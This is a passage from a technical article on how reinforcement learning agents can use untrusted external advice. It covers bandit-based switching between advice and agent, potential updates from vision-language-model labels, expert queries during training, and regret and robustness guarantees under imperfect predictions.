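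The method also depends on different policies earning different amounts of task reward, because otherwise the algorithm can't improve the weights. CartPole meets this condition from the start, since an untrained agent drops the pole in every episode and discounting makes the penalty smaller for a later fall. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, every policy earns zero until the first success, so the weights stay at their starting value of 1. If bad advice keeps the agent from the goal, learned weights can't help. The weighted reward also isn't a difference of potentials, so the policy invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

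### Choosing between the advice and the agent

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fading schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either its own estimates or the advice, then uses the episode's return to evaluate the option it chose. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks from options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying them all against using the one that seems best so far.

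Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average payoff stays the same, but here one of the options is an agent that is still learning. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrate this with two simulated options. The "expert" has a constant average payoff of 0.5. The "learner" has a payoff that starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 each time the algorithm picks it, up to a maximum (0.95 in one case). The algorithm must pick the learner 50 times before its payoff matches the expert's, and about 100 times before the average of all its payoffs passes 0.5. An epsilon-greedy algorithm with ε = 0.1 picks the option that looks worse in only about 5% of episodes, so it would need about 2,000 episodes to pick the learner 100 times. The experiment lasted 1,000 episodes, and the algorithm stayed with the expert.

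Satsangi and Behboudian propose three rules that take the learner's improvement into account:

- The lazy rule chooses between the options at random until the advice has the lower average return, then drops the advice for good.
- The racing rule also chooses at random, but drops the advice only when an optimistic forecast of its future returns is below a pessimistic forecast for the agent.
- The upper-confidence rule always picks the option with the more optimistic forecast.

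The optimistic forecasts come from small neural networks that can only predict rising returns. The lazy and racing rules can drop the advice but always keep the agent's own estimates, so the agent can still find the optimal policy.

The main test used a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal, a penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 2,000 steps. Satsangi and Behboudian tried good advice, advice that led directly away from the goal, and advice that led to an easier goal with a reward of only 5. Good advice sped up learning with all three rules. When the advice led away from the goal, the lazy rule dropped it almost at once, while the other two rules learned slightly more slowly. The easier goal was the most realistic test because following the advice brought rewards early on. The epsilon-greedy algorithm kept going to the easier goal. The upper-confidence rule found the best policy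 almost as quickly as an agent with no advice, and the racing rule took longer.

"Almost as quickly" is the best one can expect in that case, because trying the advice takes time. The plots understate this time because they count episodes, not steps. If harmful advice makes ten episodes run to the 2,000-step limit, they use as many steps as 500 direct walks to the goal.

The statistical argument behind the forecasts is also weak. It assumes that practice with one option does not improve the other, yet the advice is supposed to help because the agent learns from the episodes in which it follows that advice. It also treats successive forecasts as independent, although each reuses most of the previous one's data. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the confidence bounds.

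### Updating the potential during training

An engineer can also try to improve the advice. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change during training without affecting the optimal policy, under the matching condition described earlier. Müller and Kudenko use this result in their system. After a first phase without guidance, a vision-language model regularly labels which of two images from the agent's experience is closer to the goal, and the system updates the potential function to match the labels. The system then recalculates the shaping rewards in the agent's stored experience so that the agent doesn't keep learning from outdated ones.

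New labels extend the potential to places the agent has only just reached, but they don't correct the model's mistakes, because they don't depend on whether the agent succeeded. Müller and Kudenko checked the labels on 100 sample images from each of seven robot tasks. The labels were right 48% to 75% of the time, and a model that always chose the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. This bias does limited harm because the system puts the images in random order, so the wrong labels largely cancel and flatten the potential. Wrong labels caused by a consistent misunderstanding of the task would not cancel.

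In a controlled test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a simulated labeller of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. When more than half of the labels were wrong, the agents at first learned more slowly than agents with no shaping. Clear gains appeared at 60% accuracy. Yet Müller and Kudenko also report that all the shaped agents outperformed the unshaped baseline overall, even when every label was wrong. They suggest that a wrong potential may still have made the agents explore more efficiently. The baseline was also easy to beat, since unshaped agents in these tasks often never reached the goal. Müller and Kudenko claim that incorrect labels only reduce the gain from shaping, but elsewhere in the paper they accept that such labels could make learning slower than with no shaping.

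The agent's own value estimates could also serve as the potential. They would be free of expert mistakes, but if they start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent receives its first reward, so they couldn't help it find that reward.

Sometimes the plan can stay as it is and only its conversion into numbers needs to change. For example, the exponential potential of Müller and colleagues grows by a constant factor b with each completed step and equals the goal reward when the plan is complete. The drop in potential at the goal therefore cannot outweigh the goal reward. Shaping rewards every completed step as long as b is larger than 1/γ, which is about 1.01 for γ = 0.99.

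A larger base makes the agent search longer for the next step but shrinks the early rewards. With b = 32 and a plan of ten steps, the potential after the first step is 32⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the goal reward. That is enough to break a tie in a table where all other estimates are zero, but it would have almost no effect on a neural network. With b = 2, the potential after the first step is 1/512 of the goal reward. However, the agent can then search for only about 68 steps before the shaping rewards turn negative overall, compared with 344 for b = 32. An engineer using a neural network would probably want a smaller base, and should expect mistakes late in the plan to matter more than early ones.

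### Asking the expert during training

Advice given before training covers only the situations the expert thought of. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025), the agent asks for advice where it seems to need it. After each round of training, the agent does a test run and finds the state in which its policy is least certain. It asks the expert about that state and stores the answer. The agent can ask only a fixed number of questions.

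The expert answers with a set of preferred actions and, optionally, a condition for when they apply. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, the advice might be to move up whenever oxygen is low. In each state that meets the condition, the agent follows the advice with a probability that can decrease over time. Golivand and colleagues describe this as a soft constraint that the agent can abandon if the advice turns out to be poor.

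However, each time the agent follows the advice, it raises the estimate for the advised action slightly above the estimates for all other actions in that state. This writes the advice into Q, whereas Behboudian and colleagues keep it out. If the advice is bad, experience cannot push the advised action's estimate below the others while the agent keeps following it, so the agent can start to correct the mistake only when it follows the advice less often.

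The condition can also be too broad. Golivand and colleagues describe the game *Kangaroo*, where the player climbs ladders. If the player is n steps to the left of a ladder, at least 6ⁿ screens fit the description "left of a ladder". An answer that is right for one of these screens will apply to all of them, even if the player should do something else in some.

Asking about undecided states doesn't reliably uncover earlier wrong advice either. The method measures indecision by the entropy of the policy, which is 1.39 for a random choice among four actions. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.35 as soon as the agent prefers one action, even if that preference is wrong. At B, the old map quickly leads the agent to prefer north, so it would have no reason to ask about that square. Reserving a fixed share of the questions for frequently visited states would help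 catch such mistakes.

### Guarantees with untrusted predictions

An engineer can limit the delay by training two separate agents, one with the doubtful shaping and one without, and stopping as soon as either succeeds. If they share the training steps equally, the total is at most twice what the faster agent would have needed alone. If the unshaped agent gets only a tenth of the steps and the shaping is good, the total is about 11% more than the shaped agent would have needed alone. If the shaping is useless, the total is ten times what the unshaped agent would have needed alone.

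Golowich and Moitra (2021) prove in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* that a single learner can make a similar trade. Their agent receives a prediction Q̃(s, a) of the true value of every action in every state. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent explores without relying on the predictions.

The simplest example is a task with a single state and A actions. For the first λT of its T steps, the agent ignores the predictions and explores. It then moves any prediction outside the range supported by its own evidence to the nearest edge of that range, and always picks the action with the highest adjusted prediction.

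Exploring for λT steps costs a regret of about √(λAT). After that, the agent knows each action's value to within about √(A/(λT)). In the worst case, it loses this amount on each of the T steps, for a total of √(AT/λ). For ten actions and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| λ | Cost of exploring | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,162 | 3,162 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
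| 0.01 | 316 | 31,623 |

Setting λ to 0.01 thus makes the exploration ten times cheaper and the worst case ten times more expensive.

The predictions help only if they do not undervalue the best action. Golowich and Moitra call them a distillation if, in every state and at every step of an episode, the prediction for the best action is at least its true value. An approximate distillation allows a small error ε. In every state, at least one action a must satisfy

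Δ(a) + max(0, Q(a) − Q̃(a)) ≤ ε

where Q(a) is the true value of a and Δ(a) is how far it falls short of the best action. The action must therefore be nearly optimal, and the prediction must not undervalue it by much.

Golowich and Moitra show with an example why counting wrong predictions isn't enough. Suppose one of A actions gives a reward of 1 and the others all give slightly less. If the predictions assign the lower value to every action, only one of them is wrong, but they don't help identify the best action, so the agent has to search as if it had no predictions. If the one wrong prediction is instead about an inferior action, the agent only has to rule out that action.

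For full tasks with S states and H steps per episode, the regret has these bounds, again without logarithms:

- for any predictions: √(SATH¹⁰/λ)
- for a distillation: √(λSATH¹⁰) + √(|F|TH⁵)

The set F contains the cases where a prediction can mislead the agent, mainly inferior actions whose predicted values are at least as high as the true value of the best action. The agent gains more when F is smaller.

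The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. In a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, λ can be 0.01 only if training lasts more than 6.4 billion steps. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the regret can never exceed T, but the worst-case bound falls below T only after about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps. Golowich and Moitra did not try to reduce the dependence on H. The theorem also applies to their algorithm, which keeps upper and lower limits on every value, and not to an epsilon-greedy agent.

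### From predictions to shaping rewards

Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a potential gives every action in a state the same starting estimate, so it can serve as the prediction Q̃(s, a) = Φ(s). This prediction is a distillation exactly when the potential is never below the true value of the state, which is the admissibility condition for R-max. But the prediction for every inferior action is then also at least as high as the value of the best action, so all inferior actions belong to F. A potential used in this way therefore avoids the worst case but brings none of the gain.

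If the agent knows where each action leads, it can look one step ahead and use r + γΦ(s′) as the prediction. If the potential is perfect, this prediction identifies the best action in every state. With the old map, the prediction for stepping from C to D is 0.9 × 0 = 0, although the true value is 0.9, so the map is not a distillation. At B, the prediction for going north is 2.7, which puts that action in F. The same two mistakes therefore matter here as in the earlier analysis of starting estimates, an undervalued way through and an overvalued dead end. The dead end adds to F, while the undervalued step means the better bound no longer applies.

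### When a trusted policy is available

In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) study an agent that has untrusted advice and a baseline policy with a known performance guarantee. They measure the ratio of the agent's expected cost to the lowest possible cost. An algorithm is k-consistent if this ratio is at most k when the advice is perfect, and l-robust if it is at most l however wrong the advice is.

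If the advice consists only of actions, Li and colleagues' algorithm moves a fixed fraction λ of the way from the baseline's action to the advised one, so a larger λ means more trust in the advice. For example, if the baseline steers a vehicle by 10 degrees, the advice is 30 degrees and λ is 0.5, the agent steers by 20 degrees. More trust improves consistency but weakens robustness, and they prove that no fixed fraction gives the best of both.

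If the advice also includes predicted values, the agent can compare them with what happens. After each step, it adds the cost of that step to the predicted cost from the new state, then subtracts the cost it had predicted before the step. When costs turn out higher than predicted, the errors accumulate and the agent stays closer to the baseline. Li and colleagues prove that this version matches perfect advice exactly and that, with bad advice, its ratio exceeds the baseline's guarantee only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the task gets longer. Advice is therefore safer to use when the expert supplies expected values along with recommended actions, because the agent can detect when the values are wrong.

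This guarantee requires a baseline that already performs acceptably. A robot with a slow but reliable controller has one, while an agent learning a maze from scratch can rely only on its own exploration.
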